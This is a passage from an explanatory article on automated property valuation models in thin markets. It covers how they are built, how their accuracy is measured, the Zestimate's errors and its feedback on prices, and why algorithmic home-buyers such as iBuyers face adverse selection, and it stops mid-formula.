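# Automated valuation in thin markets and the failures of algorithmic appraisal

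## How automated valuation works and why few sales hide its errors

An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates the market value of a property or object from data, without a person's appraisal. Tax offices use AVMs to value every home in a county at once, lenders use them to check the value of a house that secures a mortgage, and property websites publish their estimates. Most initial mortgage valuations already come from such models, according to *How model assisted valuation delivers large-scale property valuations*, guidance from the Valuation Office Agency, the British government body that values property for tax. Similar models now price paintings, trading cards and digital collectibles.

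The ground truth for such an estimate is the price a buyer pays. Shares in a large company sell every second, but a house may not sell again for ten or twenty years, and a painting may not sell again in its owner's lifetime. The delay matters most in a thin market, where few similar items sell in a given period and each price is weak evidence about the next. The model's builders then have few prices to fit it to, and its users have few to check it against. The best-known case is Zillow Offers, a business that the American property company Zillow ran until 2021, buying homes at prices that an AVM helped to set.

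### From sales to an estimate

The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), the professional body for property tax assessors, describes how to build an AVM in its *Standard on Automated Valuation Models* (2018). The analyst collects recent sales and discards those that do not reflect the market, such as a transfer between relatives. For each remaining sale, the analyst records the property's floor area, land area, age, condition and location. The analyst then chooses a formula relating these features to price, and a computer finds the numbers that make the formula fit the sales best. The analyst tests the formula on sales left out of the fitting (a holdout sample), then adjusts and retests it until the errors are acceptable. Only then is it applied to homes that have not sold.

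The classic formula is the hedonic model, which explains price by an item's measurable features. Ahmed and Hawkins (2026), in *Residential Price Modeling using Spatially Validated Machine Learning Methods*, credit the theory to the economist Sherwin Rosen. In its usual form it reads:

log(price) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + ε

The x's are the features of the home, the b's are the effects the computer estimates from past sales, and b₀ is a starting level. The error term ε covers everything else that affected the price, such as the view, a smell of damp or a buyer in a hurry. *GenZ* (2025), a paper on combining language models with statistical ones, explains that modellers use the logarithm because some features multiply a price instead of adding a fixed sum to it. If the estimated effect of a garage is 0.08, a garage multiplies the price by about 1.083, which adds about $16,700 to a $200,000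 home and $50,000 to a $600,000 one.

To value an unsold home, the analyst enters its features, sets ε to zero and undoes the logarithm. But the home has its own ε, which nobody will know until it sells.

A repeat-sales index gets around the missing features by comparing each home with itself. If a house sold in 2015 and again in 2022, and nobody altered it in between, everything fixed about the house cancels out of the difference between the two log prices, leaving the movement of the market plus some noise. Averaging over many such pairs gives an index that can bring an old sale price up to date. However, the method discards every home with only one sale. *Achieving a Hyperlocal Housing Price Index* (Ren, Fox and Bruce, 2015) cites a finding by the economists Karl Case and Robert Shiller that such homes made up 93% to 97% of transactions over 16 years in areas such as Atlanta and Chicago.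 Individual homes also deviate from the index. *Estimating Loan-to-Value and Foreclosure Behavior* (Korteweg and Sorensen, 2012) puts the yearly volatility of a single home's price around the common trend at 28% in Alameda County, California. In its model the uncertainty grows with the square root of time, so a price from four years ago is twice as uncertain a guide as a price from last year.

Another approach imitates the human appraiser. The program picks a few recent sales of similar items, known as comparable sales, adjusts their prices for the differences and takes an average. *Irish Property Price Estimation Using A Flexible Geo-spatial Smoothing Approach* (2021) applies a nearest-neighbour method of this sort alongside hedonic regression, and finds the plain regression too simple for the curved patterns in some of its variables. This method needs no formula for the whole market, and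 it picks up whatever the neighbours have in common, such as a good school or a noisy road, even if the data doesn't record it, but it only works where neighbours have sold.

Gradient-boosted trees replace the single formula with hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts homes by a series of yes-or-no questions (more than 150 square metres? built before 1940?) and assigns a value to each final group. The first tree gives a rough estimate, and each later tree adds a small correction fitted to the errors that remain. The model can therefore learn that a garage is worth more in one district than in another without an analyst specifying it. The gain in accuracy is moderate. In *Fair Property Tax*, Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees and a linear hedonic regression on 344,607 sales from Cook County, which contains Chicago. On 38,290 later sales, the trees missed the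 price by 21.2% on average and the regression by 24.1%, though the two models processed the features differently.

The advantage seems to shrink where sales are scarce. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026) describes a study of American commercial property by Deppner and colleagues. Boosting brought valuations closer to eventual sale prices, but by less than it does for housing, because commercial data are sparser and less uniform. This is to be expected, since each tree still averages the sales in its final groups, and an average of only a few sales is unreliable.

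### The two parts of a thin market

Part of the problem is the small number of sales in each neighbourhood. Ren and colleagues divided 124,480 house sales in the city of Seattle between 1997 and 2013 by month and by census tract, the neighbourhood-sized unit of the American census. Of 140 tracts, 114 averaged fewer than five sales a month, and 16 averaged fewer than one. The IAAO asks for at least five sales for every feature in a model and prefers fifteen, so a model with 20 features needs at least 100 sales and preferably 300. A neighbourhood with four sales a month would take about two years to reach 100 and more than six to reach 300, by which time the early prices would be badly out of date.

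The other part comes from differences between properties that the data do not record. Four sales of identical flats in one tower would nearly settle the value of a fifth, but four sales of old farmhouses would not, because the state of the roof, the damp and the access road can matter as much as the floor area. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, describe how buyers and sellers negotiate with the help of tours, inspections and appraisals, while most tax assessors work from the comparatively sparse data they can collect at scale. Anything the buyer saw that is missing from the database ends up in ε.

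An AVM has trouble when few items sell and those items differ in ways the data don't record. Having few sales does little harm if the items are alike, and unrecorded differences average out if thousands of items sell.

Modellers can supplement scarce sales with other evidence, but each method adds an assumption. The IAAO suggests using sales from several past years, adjusted to today's price level, but the local price trend needed for the adjustment comes from the same few sales. It also allows independent appraisals of unsold homes to stand in for sales, which substitutes an opinion for a missing price. Ren and colleagues instead used evidence from across the city. Their model groups tracts whose prices have moved together, whether or not they adjoin, since waterfront tracts far apart can have more in common than near neighbours do. Prices in the University District, which is full of students,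 followed a different path from those in the tracts around it. Grouping reduced uncertainty most in the tracts with the fewest sales, where a wrong grouping would also be hardest to notice.

As a last resort, the analyst can decline to give a value. The IAAO advises, for example, that an AVM should give no value for an expensive new development when the model contains few similar sales.

### Measures of accuracy

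Every common measure of accuracy starts from the percentage error, which is the estimate minus the sale price, divided by the sale price. Suppose a lender requests AVM values for six homes. The AVM returns five, and when those five homes sell, the errors are −12%, −4%, +2%, +7% and +25%.

The hit rate is the share of requests that produce a value, here five in six, or 83%. The median absolute percentage error is the error, as a share of sale price, that half of a model's estimates stay within. Ignoring signs, the errors here are 2%, 4%, 7%, 12% and 25%, so the median is 7%. Three in five estimates, or 60%, are within 10% of the price. The forecast standard deviation (FSD) measures the spread of the errors, about 14% in this small sample. An AVM vendor may attach an FSD to each valuation, and about 68% of errors should then be no larger than one FSD, according to Freddie Mac, a large American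 mortgage company. That proportion assumes the errors follow a bell curve. A range built this way for one home is a prediction interval, meant to contain the sale price with a stated probability.

A vendor whose software doesn't value difficult homes will report a better median error but a worse hit rate, so either figure is of little use without the other. A test also overstates an AVM's accuracy if the model's data already include the home's asking price.

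More seriously, the median absolute percentage error doesn't show whether a model tends to value homes too high or too low. The European AVM Alliance's *Glossary of Terms & Definitions* divides accuracy into bias, the tendency to err to one side, and dispersion, the scatter of the errors. The median absolute percentage error ignores whether each error is positive or negative, so it can't separate the two. An unbiased model whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% has a median absolute percentage error of 6.7%, and 68% of its estimates fall within 10% of the sale price. If every estimate were raised by 3% of the sale price, the median error would rise only to 7.1%, and the share within 10% would fall only to 66%. A company that bought thousands of homes at those estimates would overpay by 3% on average, though the model's published accuracy would hardly have changed.

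### How many sales it takes to see an error

Suppose that individual sale prices scatter around a good model's values with a standard deviation of 10%. The average of n independent sales is then uncertain by 10% divided by the square root of n, which is 2% for 25 local sales and 5% for four. A model that takes its local price level from four sales can easily be 5% too high by chance alone.

The same arithmetic determines how long it takes to detect the error. Suppose an AVM overestimates every home in a neighbourhood by 3%, and the AVM's owner wants the average error to be two standard errors from zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Two standard errors are 2 × 10%/√n, and setting that equal to 3% gives n = (20/3)², or about 45 resales. Collecting that many takes three or four days at 400 resales a month and eleven months at four a month.

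Eleven months is an optimistic estimate, because with 45 resales the owner would detect a true error of 3% only about half the time. The observed average is as likely to fall below the 3% threshold as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the owner needs about 90 resales, which would take nearly two years. The assumed scatter of 10% is also optimistic. In Cook County, Acevedo Villena and colleagues found a typical error on log prices of 0.289 for their boosted trees, or roughly 29%. If errors within one neighbourhood were that large, a 3% bias would take about 370 sales to reach two standard errors, or nearly eight years at four sales a month.

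Local prices can easily move by more than 3% over eleven months. The owner then has to use the same 45 prices to distinguish an old overestimate from a recent market fall.

A company active in a hundred such neighbourhoods can pool its 400 resales a month. An error common to all the neighbourhoods would then show within days of the homes reselling. But pooling does not help detect local errors. If the model is 5% too high in half of the neighbourhoods and 5% too low in the other half, the pooled average error is zero.

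### Only sold items can be tested

Every measure above needs a sale price, so an AVM's accuracy can only be measured on items that sold. Whether that figure holds for the rest depends partly on how the analyst chose the test. Ahmed and Hawkins fitted boosted trees to about 19,400 homes in Rawalpindi and Islamabad. When they set test homes aside at random, the model explained 92% to 93% of the variation in log prices. When they divided the cities into five areas and tested the model on an area it had not been fitted to, the share fell to between 11% and 68%. A random test home usually has neighbours among the homes used for fitting, and its price can nearly be inferred from theirs. The test by area is deliberately severe, since even a thin market has some sales, but it is closer than the random test to the case of an unsold home in a district with hardly any sales.

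Accuracy tests need sale prices, so they leave out homes that did not sell, which may differ from those that did. *A rapidly updating stratified mix-adjusted median property price index model* (2020) cites a study in which 7% of detached houses resold during the study period, compared with 30% of apartments. One explanation is that young owners buy small, cheap homes and soon move on. An index or accuracy figure based on resales then overrepresents starter homes, and may be a poor guide to the value of a large house whose owner has stayed for thirty years.

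The timing of sales also depends on how values have changed. Korteweg and Sorensen found that homes that have gained value are more likely to sell in the ordinary way, while those that have lost value are more likely to end in foreclosure. In a falling market many owners wait to sell, so the recorded prices come disproportionately from homes that have held their value. The shortage of sales is itself a sign that values have dropped, but a model fitted only to sale prices leaves it out.

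Korteweg and Sorensen measured how this affects the estimated share of homes that are "underwater", or worth less than the mortgage on them. Near the end of their data, in 2008, updating each home's last price with a repeat-sales index put the share at 20%. One problem is that this method gives every home the average change. If prices rise by 5% on average, half the homes may have gained 15% while the other half lost 5%, and owners in the second half can be underwater even though the index rose. Allowing for that spread raised the estimate to 30%. Also allowing for which homes sold gave between 28% and 37%, depending on the assumptions, so in this case ignoring the spread caused more of the error than ignoring the selection. Recent index values are also often revised downward once later sales come in, so an AVM that relies on the newest value takes on an error that can't yet be seen. Korteweg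 and Sorensen's model cut the average long-term revision from 13% to 7%.

Other studies also find selection bias, but with different effects. Jud and Seaks (1994) applied a standard statistical correction for selection to estimates of house-price growth and confirmed that the bias was significant. *Selection bias in housing price indexes* (2023) found that selection among resold homes made Florida prices between 2002 and 2020 look considerably more volatile than they were. So one cannot assume that the bias always makes the market look better than it is, or correct for it with a fixed discount.

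The strongest evidence against this worry comes from Smith and colleagues, who studied 26 million American sales. They found no significant differences in key recorded features between the homes that sold and all the homes that assessors value, and reweighting the sales to resemble the full stock changed their results little. For ordinary houses across a whole country, the problem may be smaller than the theory suggests. But the comparison covers only recorded features, so if a cracked foundation keeps a house off the market, that house looks the same in the data as the sound one next door that sold. The selection is even stronger when the AVM's estimate becomes an offer to buy, because owners who know about the crack are the most willing to accept, which economists call adverse selection.

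## The Zestimate and its published accuracy

The best-known AVM is the Zestimate, a free estimate of market value that Zillow shows on each home's web page. Zillow introduced it in 2006 and now publishes one for more than 110 million American homes, according to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*. The company updates the estimates several times a week and tells readers not to treat them as appraisals. Nobody at Zillow can manually change the estimate for a single home, so an owner who disagrees with it can only correct the facts about the home that it uses.

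Those facts come from county records, tax assessments, details that owners submit, and multiple listing services, the local databases where estate agents post homes for sale. They include the home's size, location and earlier sales. If the home is for sale, the model also uses the asking price, the agent's description and the number of days on the market. Where a neighbourhood has few sales, Zillow uses data from similar neighbourhoods across an area as large as a county. It excludes resales of foreclosed homes, which usually sell at a steep discount. The model also doesn't account for a new kitchen if nobody reported it to Zillow or the assessor.

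The Zestimate's median absolute percentage error fell from 13.6% at launch to 8% by 2015, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Are Zillow's home price estimates accurate?* Among large metropolitan areas, the error ranged from 5% in Washington to 9.5% in Pittsburgh. Zillow could not produce an estimate in Houston, San Antonio, Kansas City or St. Louis. Texas does not require anyone to disclose sale prices, so a shortage of known prices is the likely reason in Houston and San Antonio.

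Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, describe the Zestimate of 2019 as a comparable-sales model. It might average hundreds of similar homes, of which Zillow's site usually showed five to ten. In June 2021 Zillow moved to a neural network, a model made of layers of simple calculations whose weights a computer adjusts to fit past sales. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, found that the average error fell from 4.36% in the three months before the update to 3.41% in the three months after. The largest error among the most accurate 95% of estimates fell from 23.41% to 16.37%.

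### Two error figures

*How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* (Firks, 2026) reports the median errors Zillow published as of August 8, 2026: 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes off it. Firks is an estate agent in Naperville, near Chicago, where the median home sells for $594,644. At that price, the median errors equal about $10,600 for a home on the market and about $42,800 for one off it.

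The larger, off-market figure is the relevant one for almost every owner. HouseCanary's *Why Prelist Benchmarks Matter More for AVM Accuracy*, a page by a company that sells AVMs, puts the share of homes off the market at 98% to 99%. The off-market error has also stopped improving. In March 2022, Fu, Jin and Liu noted published errors of 1.9% on the market and 6.9% off it. Over the next four years, the on-market error fell slightly and the off-market error rose slightly. The mix of homes sold also changed, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the model got worse.

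Neither median gives much information about the large errors. Firks reports that in the Chicago area the on-market median error was 1.89%, and 96.1% of estimates came within 10% of the sale price. If the errors followed a bell curve with that median, only about one estimate in 2,800 would miss by more than 10%, or about 16 of the roughly 43,800 homes in the sample. The actual share was 3.9%, or about 1,700 homes. Most listed homes are easy to value, so the median reflects the errors on those homes rather than on the few that are very hard to value.

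The homes that are hardest to value may have no Zestimate. Zillow holds data on more than 125 million homes, and roughly one in eight has no published estimate. Zillow's reasons include incomplete records, too much uncertainty and too few recent sales nearby. In an older explanation, the company also said that its published estimates are less accurate where sales are few or homes are unusual.

### The asking price as an input

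Firks explains that for listed homes, Zillow compares the recorded sale price with the last Zestimate it showed before the home went "pending", which is when the seller has accepted an offer. By then the model has the asking price, which the owner and the agent chose after walking through the house. The asking price therefore gives the model much of the information that would otherwise be left in the error term ε.

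Fu, Jin and Liu tracked the Zestimates of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh by collecting their Zillow pages roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. In Boston, the average Zestimate rose from $782,000 just before listing to $827,000 just after, closing about 90% of the gap to the average asking price of $831,000. The Zestimate closed about 85% of the gap in Pittsburgh and 65% in Austin. The range that Zillow displays around each estimate also narrowed sharply after listing.

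Zillow's on-market error of 1.78% is impressive only to the extent that it beats the error of the asking price itself, and the headline figure doesn't include that comparison. If half of all homes sell within 2% of the asking price, a program that just repeats the asking price will have a median error of 2% or less without using any other housing data.

It is reasonable to use the asking price when predicting what a listed house will sell for, because it is strong evidence and a buyer should want the best prediction available. The property-news outlet Inman (2017) covered an early dispute on this point, after a study commissioned by Zillow's rival Redfin found Redfin's valuations of listed homes considerably more accurate than Zillow's. Inman asked whether an estimate that includes the asking price is more useful than one that excludes it. The answer depends on the user, since an owner deciding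 what to ask and a bank refinancing a mortgage have no asking price to supply.

A Zestimate is therefore also a poor second opinion on a price already listed. Firks describes sellers who check the Zestimate a week after listing, see that it has moved towards their price, and take this as confirmation. He advises sellers to write down the Zestimate before they list. Zillow says that the estimate does not simply mirror the list price. Zillow may also return a home to the off-market method if the home stays unsold for unusually long, in some cases about a year.

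### Tests that freeze the estimate

A fairer way to test off-market estimates is to save estimates for every home and, when one sells, compare its price with the last estimate saved before it was listed. HouseCanary calls this a pre-list benchmark. Months may pass between that estimate and the sale, however, and any change in the market during that time counts as the model's error.

The tester also has to save the estimates when they are published. Zillow shows a chart of each home's past Zestimates, but Fu, Jin and Liu note that Zillow fills it in by running a later version of the model on older data. In their records, the past values changed for most homes after updates in April and October 2019. Zillow says it never lets later sales influence these historical values. Even so, anyone who compares old sales with the chart may be testing a model that did not exist when the homes sold.

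Lee Kennedy runs AVMetrics, a company that tests AVMs for lenders. In a submission to American regulators, Kennedy (2023) describes sending vendors between 750,000 and 1.2 million recently sold homes each quarter, without the prices. The vendors return their estimates within 48 hours, and AVMetrics checks that no model had access to the sale price. However, the asking price was still available, because the agent had published it weeks earlier. Kennedy reports that models relied on it enough to skew the results, and that AVMetrics has since introduced a method that keeps them from anchoring to it. Kennedy adds that most vendors now consider this the fairer test.

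Clear Capital's *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* recommends checking models against appraisals made for refinancing, where the home isn't for sale and has no asking price. This prevents the asking price from influencing the estimate, but it replaces the sale price with an appraiser's opinion. Clear Capital and HouseCanary both sell AVMs and AVMetrics sells tests, so all three gain if lenders distrust the usual accuracy figures. Still, Zillow's own list of inputs confirms that asking prices feed into its estimates, as they describe.

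Independent tests also show variation in accuracy that a national figure can hide. Kennedy (2021) divided homes in Los Angeles County into nine groups by type and price, and no model was recommended for all nine. For one of the best AVMs, 3% of valuations had very low confidence, and nearly a third of those were at least 20% too high.

### Whether published estimates move prices

Zillow writes that the Zestimate is "intended to track the market, not drive it." Economists have tested whether that is how it works out.

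Fu, Huang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, studied 4,027 homes listed in 140 Pittsburgh neighbourhoods between February and October 2019. They built a structural model of how sellers choose a price and buyers decide whether to pay it, fitted it to the listings and sales, and used it to calculate what would have happened without the Zestimate. With the Zestimate, buyers' surplus (the value of the home to the buyer minus the price) was 5.94% higher on average and sellers' profit 4.36% higher, according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025). A Carnegie Mellon summary, Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*, gives 5.4% and 4.2%.

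Both sides can gain because a seller who is surer of a home's value will wait for a buyer who especially wants it, instead of taking an early low offer. Poorer neighbourhoods gained most, even though the Zestimate was less accurate there, because people there had less information before. INFORMS puts the rise in sellers' profit at 4.78% in poorer neighbourhoods and 4.21% in wealthier ones. It adds that making the Zestimate as accurate in poorer neighbourhoods as in wealthier ones would increase the total economic surplus by a further 31%.

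This is a good argument that an imperfect estimate can be better than none. But the gains are measured against a simulated market without Zestimates. The model also assumes that the Zestimate is right on average, so it can't show what happens if the estimates for a whole district are too high. Miller also notes that the model leaves out bidding wars and buyers who compare several homes at once.

Fu, Jin and Liu looked more directly for the Zestimate's effect on prices. A better house tends to have both a higher Zestimate and a higher price, so they isolated the effect by using the three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019. Each update abruptly changed how features such as floor area affected the Zestimate, and buyers' tastes are unlikely to have changed in the same way in the same week. A 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.73%, or by 0.58% for homes listed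 within about a month of an update.

The effect on the final price was smaller. With the asking price held fixed, a 1% higher Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.08%. That estimate, based on 1,059 sales, is imprecise and excludes any effect the Zestimate has through the asking price. Malik and Manzoor, who also used algorithm updates, estimated that on average 15% of a change in the Zestimate carries over to the sale price, so adding $10,000 to a Zestimate would add about $1,500 to the expected sale price.

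*Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, a dissertation, similarly reports that sellers whose Zestimates were too high asked too much, later cut their asking prices by 2% and waited three days longer for a sale. They still received more than sellers of similar houses whose Zestimates were too low. They were also more likely to withdraw their homes from sale, so some of the worst overestimates may never enter the accuracy figures.

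### Why influence makes a model look accurate

Suppose a home would sell for V if no estimate existed, the published estimate is Z, and the sale price moves a fraction r of the way from V to Z. The sale price is then

P = V + r(Z − V)

and the error that a tester can measure is

Z − P = (1 − r)(Z − V)

The measured error is smaller than the true error, Z − V, by the fraction r, even though the model is no better. Take a home that would have fetched $400,000 and has a Zestimate of $440,000. If the price moves 15% of the way toward the estimate, which is Malik and Manzoor's average, the home sells for $406,000. The estimate was $40,000 too high, but the recorded error is $34,000. If the same 15% applied to all off-market estimates, the published median error of 7.20% would correspond to a true median of about 8.5%. If buyers and sellers adopted the estimate as the price, r would be 1 and the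 measured error would be zero, however wrong the estimate was.

Listing a home creates another feedback loop. The existing Zestimate influences the asking price, Zillow then uses the asking price to calculate a new Zestimate, and the home usually sells for close to both. Close agreement among the three figures is therefore weak evidence that any of them matches what buyers would have paid if there had been no Zestimate.

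The influenced price also becomes data for valuing other homes. Malik and Manzoor found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more. In their theoretical model, this loop makes the algorithm overstate its accuracy, people then rely on it more, and prices can end up unrelated to what buyers would otherwise have paid. They cite the June 2021 update as a possible sign of overconfidence, because the average width of Zillow's displayed range grew from 22.69% to 24.66% even though the errors shrank. However, Zillow may simply have changed how it calculates the range.

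The extreme outcome looks unlikely in an ordinary city. Fu, Jin and Liu simulated a market of 10,000 similar homes and raised the Zestimates by 20% on average. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks, because only part of the error carried over at each step. They also examined the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when homes sold for unexpectedly high prices relative to their asking prices in some postal districts and unexpectedly low ones in others. The gap between the two groups faded within a few months.

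However, their correction works partly by averaging over many comparable homes, and the pandemic test excluded the postal districts with the fewest sales. The reassuring result therefore doesn't extend to thin markets, where one mistaken price carries more weight in the next estimate. Even an error that fades within a year makes the model look more accurate than it is until then.

### Chatbots as home valuers

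Sellers now also ask general-purpose chatbots what their homes are worth. RISMedia's *How Brokers Are Pivoting Pricing Conversations Amid Rise in AI-Driven Valuations* (2026) includes interviews with three American estate agents, who all said automated values come up more often with clients. Michael Oliver, a broker in Tucson, described sellers who arrive with a price from ChatGPT or Claude. He called such values "a very informed opinion". Daniel Kramp, an agent in New York, said the chatbots rely on past data and floor area and often overlook the layout, the view or the quality of a renovation.

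These anecdotes come from people whose trade competes with the chatbots, and they don't include a count of how often the chatbots were wrong. RISMedia also cites a September 2026 study of Zestimates based on interviews with 15 property professionals, who said automated estimates add friction to their dealings with clients. That study also gathered opinions and did not compare the estimates with sale prices.

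Measuring a chatbot's accuracy would take the same frozen test as any other AVM, but the tester would also have to record the chatbot's version and the exact question, because either can change the answer. The reply would have to be saved before the home is listed. The tester would need to take particular care with web access, because a chatbot that can search may base its answer on the asking price or the Zestimate. If it uses the Zestimate, a seller who consults both does not get two independent estimates.

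## What economists found about companies that buy homes by algorithm

Zillow loses little money when a Zestimate is wrong, because publishing an estimate does not oblige the company to buy the home. iBuyers, which first appeared in 2014, use an AVM to help them make fast cash offers for homes, which they then resell. An estimate that is 5% too high can turn a profitable purchase into a loss.

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) uses these companies to study why hardly any dealers bought and resold ordinary homes before the iBuyers. Most owners have to sell one home before they can buy the next, and a listed home takes about three months to sell, so many would presumably pay a dealer to take the house at once, as dealers do with used cars. The paper first circulated in December 2020, and Columbia Business School lists it as forthcoming in the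 *Journal of Political Economy*.

### What the companies paid and earned

The July 2022 revision uses property deeds from Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, between 2013 and 2018. iBuyers often buy through subsidiaries, so Buchak and colleagues searched the deeds for names such as "OD Arizona D LLC", which shares Opendoor's address. They found about 6,000 purchases and 7,400 resales by Opendoor, Offerpad, Knock, Zillow and Redfin, alongside more than 880,000 other transactions. The companies' share of transactions in Phoenix grew from roughly 1% in 2015 to 6% in 2018, and it reached 2% to 4% in the other four markets.

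After buying a home, an iBuyer usually listed it as any owner would. It asked 2.3% more than ordinary sellers asked for similar homes, and cut the price if nobody bought. The companies held the median home for about 100 days. They did little to improve the homes. Only 2% of their listings mentioned a renovation, compared with 29% of listings by flippers, investors who resell a house within a year of buying it.

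iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers paid for homes with the same recorded features in the same postal district and quarter. On the average home that discount came to $9,000. They then resold at 1.6% more than other sellers got, or about $4,000. The two together roughly account for the gross spread of 5% between the purchase price and the resale price. Sellers also paid a service fee of 6.5% to 7.5%, where an estate agent would have charged 6% or less. A quick sale therefore cost the owner at least 4% to 5% of the home's value on top of the usual costs.

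The 5% spread leaves out both fee income and the costs of wages, interest, repairs and property tax, so it isn't profit. It varied from home to home, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. If the spreads followed a bell curve, the companies resold about 22% of homes for less than they had paid.

The spread also covers only homes the companies had already resold. At the end of 2018 they still owned about 1,500 homes, equal to a quarter of all the purchases in the data. Most of these were probably recent purchases, but the homes hardest to resell stay in stock the longest, so the true spread was probably somewhat lower. The margin may also have been shrinking, as the paper puts the purchase discount at 2.7% and the resale premium at 0.5% for 2018 alone.

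Buchak and colleagues argue that faults missing from the deeds don't explain why iBuyers paid less for homes. Faulty homes would also have resold for less, but these resold at a premium within months, with little renovation. This argument is convincing for the average purchase. But it also implies that the average purchase was not a bad one, so any evidence that owners of bad homes were a threat to the companies has to come from homes the companies did not buy.

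### The homes they avoided

To find out which homes suit an algorithm, Buchak and colleagues fitted a hedonic model to sales from 2006 to 2012, before any iBuyer could have influenced prices. They then checked which features were associated with large pricing errors. Homes more than 50 years old and homes on large plots were the hardest to price. They used listings in a similar way to identify homes likely to sell within 90 days.

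iBuyers bought no homes in the hardest-to-price quarter, even in areas where they were active. Nor did they buy homes with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. In 2018, when the companies made about 5% of purchases, a predicted error 10 points higher lowered the chance that an iBuyer bought the home by about 0.8 percentage points. A 10-point better chance of a sale within 90 days raised it by about 0.4 points. Gregor Matvos, one of the economists, told the radio reporters Vanek Smith and Ma that iBuyers concentrated on standardized houses in a narrow price range, which a computer can price "pretty darn well".

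So the service was available mainly to the owners who needed it least. An instant offer would most help someone whose odd old house might take a year to sell, but iBuyers weren't buying such houses.

However, deeds record completed sales, not offers. The hardest quarter may be empty because the companies made no offers there, or because owners refused low ones. A company might also avoid old houses just because they cost more to repair. The study can't separate these explanations.

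More direct evidence comes from the hard-to-price homes that iBuyers did buy. iBuyers earned lower yearly returns on these homes than other owners of similarly hard-to-price homes did, and took longer to resell them than easier-to-price ones. This pattern would appear if sellers knew about hidden faults. But slow resales may explain part of the difference in returns, because the same gap between purchase and resale price gives a lower yearly return when the home is held longer.

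Buchak and colleagues also found that a home's recorded features, together with a separate price level for each postal district in each quarter, explained 83% of the variation in the prices iBuyers paid. The figure was 68% for transactions without an iBuyer. They conclude that other buyers use information that a hedonic model lacks, such as the view or the state of the house next door.

The 15-point gap probably exaggerates the difference. iBuyers bought newer and more uniform homes, whose prices are easier to explain whoever buys them. The 6,000 purchases are also spread over so many districts and quarters that some price levels are estimated from very few homes and fit them too closely. With one price level per district and one per quarter, instead of one for every combination, the figures are 74% and 68%.

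### How a model that is right on average loses money

Suppose a model values every house in a district at $300,000. Half the houses are really worth $315,000 and half $285,000, for reasons only the owners know. The company offers $288,000, 4% below its estimate, and owners will accept up to 6% below the true value to sell quickly.

The owner of a better house will take no less than $296,100 and refuses the company's offer of $288,000. The owner of a worse house would take $267,900 and accepts. The company therefore buys only the worse houses, which are worth $285,000, and loses $3,000 on each before any costs. Yet the model's average error is zero, because it undervalues half the houses by $15,000 and overvalues the other half by the same amount.

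If the hidden difference is instead 1% either way, the houses are worth $303,000 and $297,000. The owners of the better houses will now take anything above $284,820, so everyone accepts. The company gains $15,000 on half the houses and $9,000 on the others, or $12,000 on average.

The change between these two cases is sudden. As long as the hidden difference is below about 2.1%, all owners accept and the company gains an average of $12,000 per house. Just above 2.1%, the owners of the better half of the houses decline, so the company buys half as many houses and gains less than half as much on each. At 4% it breaks even, and above that it loses money on every house it buys.

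If the hidden difference is 5%, the company can bring back the better houses by raising its offer to $296,100. It would then earn an average of $3,900, or 1.3% of its estimate, which repairs and interest could easily use up. Lowering the offer to $267,900 would earn it $17,100 on each purchase, but it would buy only the worse houses, at almost 11% below its own estimate. To choose between these offers, the company also has to know the size of the hidden difference, which isn't in its data.

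The model overvalues every house the company buys by $15,000, and the company only discovers this when it resells the houses. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the error, because the model is right on average across all the houses that sell in the district.

The loss comes from adverse selection, because the offer attracts only the owners of the worse houses. In *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), Amit Seru, another of the economists, explains this by calling the better houses peaches and the worse ones lemons. If the company offers the average price of the two, the owner of a peach wonders why the offer is so low, while the owner of a lemon is delighted. Seru adds that pricing errors on "cookie-cutter" homes should mostly cancel out across a large portfolio. In the worked example, the errors cancel out only if the owners of both kinds of house accept.

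A company can also overpay when the owner knows nothing about the house that the company doesn't. Suppose two iBuyers make independent, unbiased estimates of its value, each with a standard deviation of 5%, and both deduct the same discount. The owner sells to the higher bidder, whose estimate is on average 2.8% too high. With three bidders, the highest estimate is on average 4.2% too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. An overestimate of 2.8% would use up most of a 3.6% discount. The effect is smaller if the companies use similar data and make the same mistakes. A careful bidder can lower its offers to allow for it, but will then lose many houses to less careful bidders.

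### A model of the whole market

In the example, the owners' patience is fixed and the company resells at once. To see what happens when patience and resale time vary, Buchak and colleagues built a search model, a mathematical description of a market in which buyers and sellers take time to find each other.

In the model, an owner is content until something changes, such as a new job, and then wants to move. Some movers are patient and others are in a hurry, but all must sell their old home before they can buy another. An owner who lists the home waits for a buyer. Buyers and sellers meet at the rate

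λ × (number of sellers) × (number of buyers)

where a higher λ means a more liquid market. The owner can instead sell to an iBuyer, which completes the purchase in 15 days.

About 11% of homes need a repair that the owner knows about. "Repair" here stands for any hidden drawback, including a bad smell or noisy neighbours. An ordinary buyer finds it by inspecting the home. The iBuyer gets only a quick signal that the home is good or bad, and the signal is sometimes wrong. In slightly simplified form, the company chooses the price p that makes its expected profit as large as possible:

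expected profit = Σ P(type | signal) × P(owner accepts p | type) × (V − p − repair cost)

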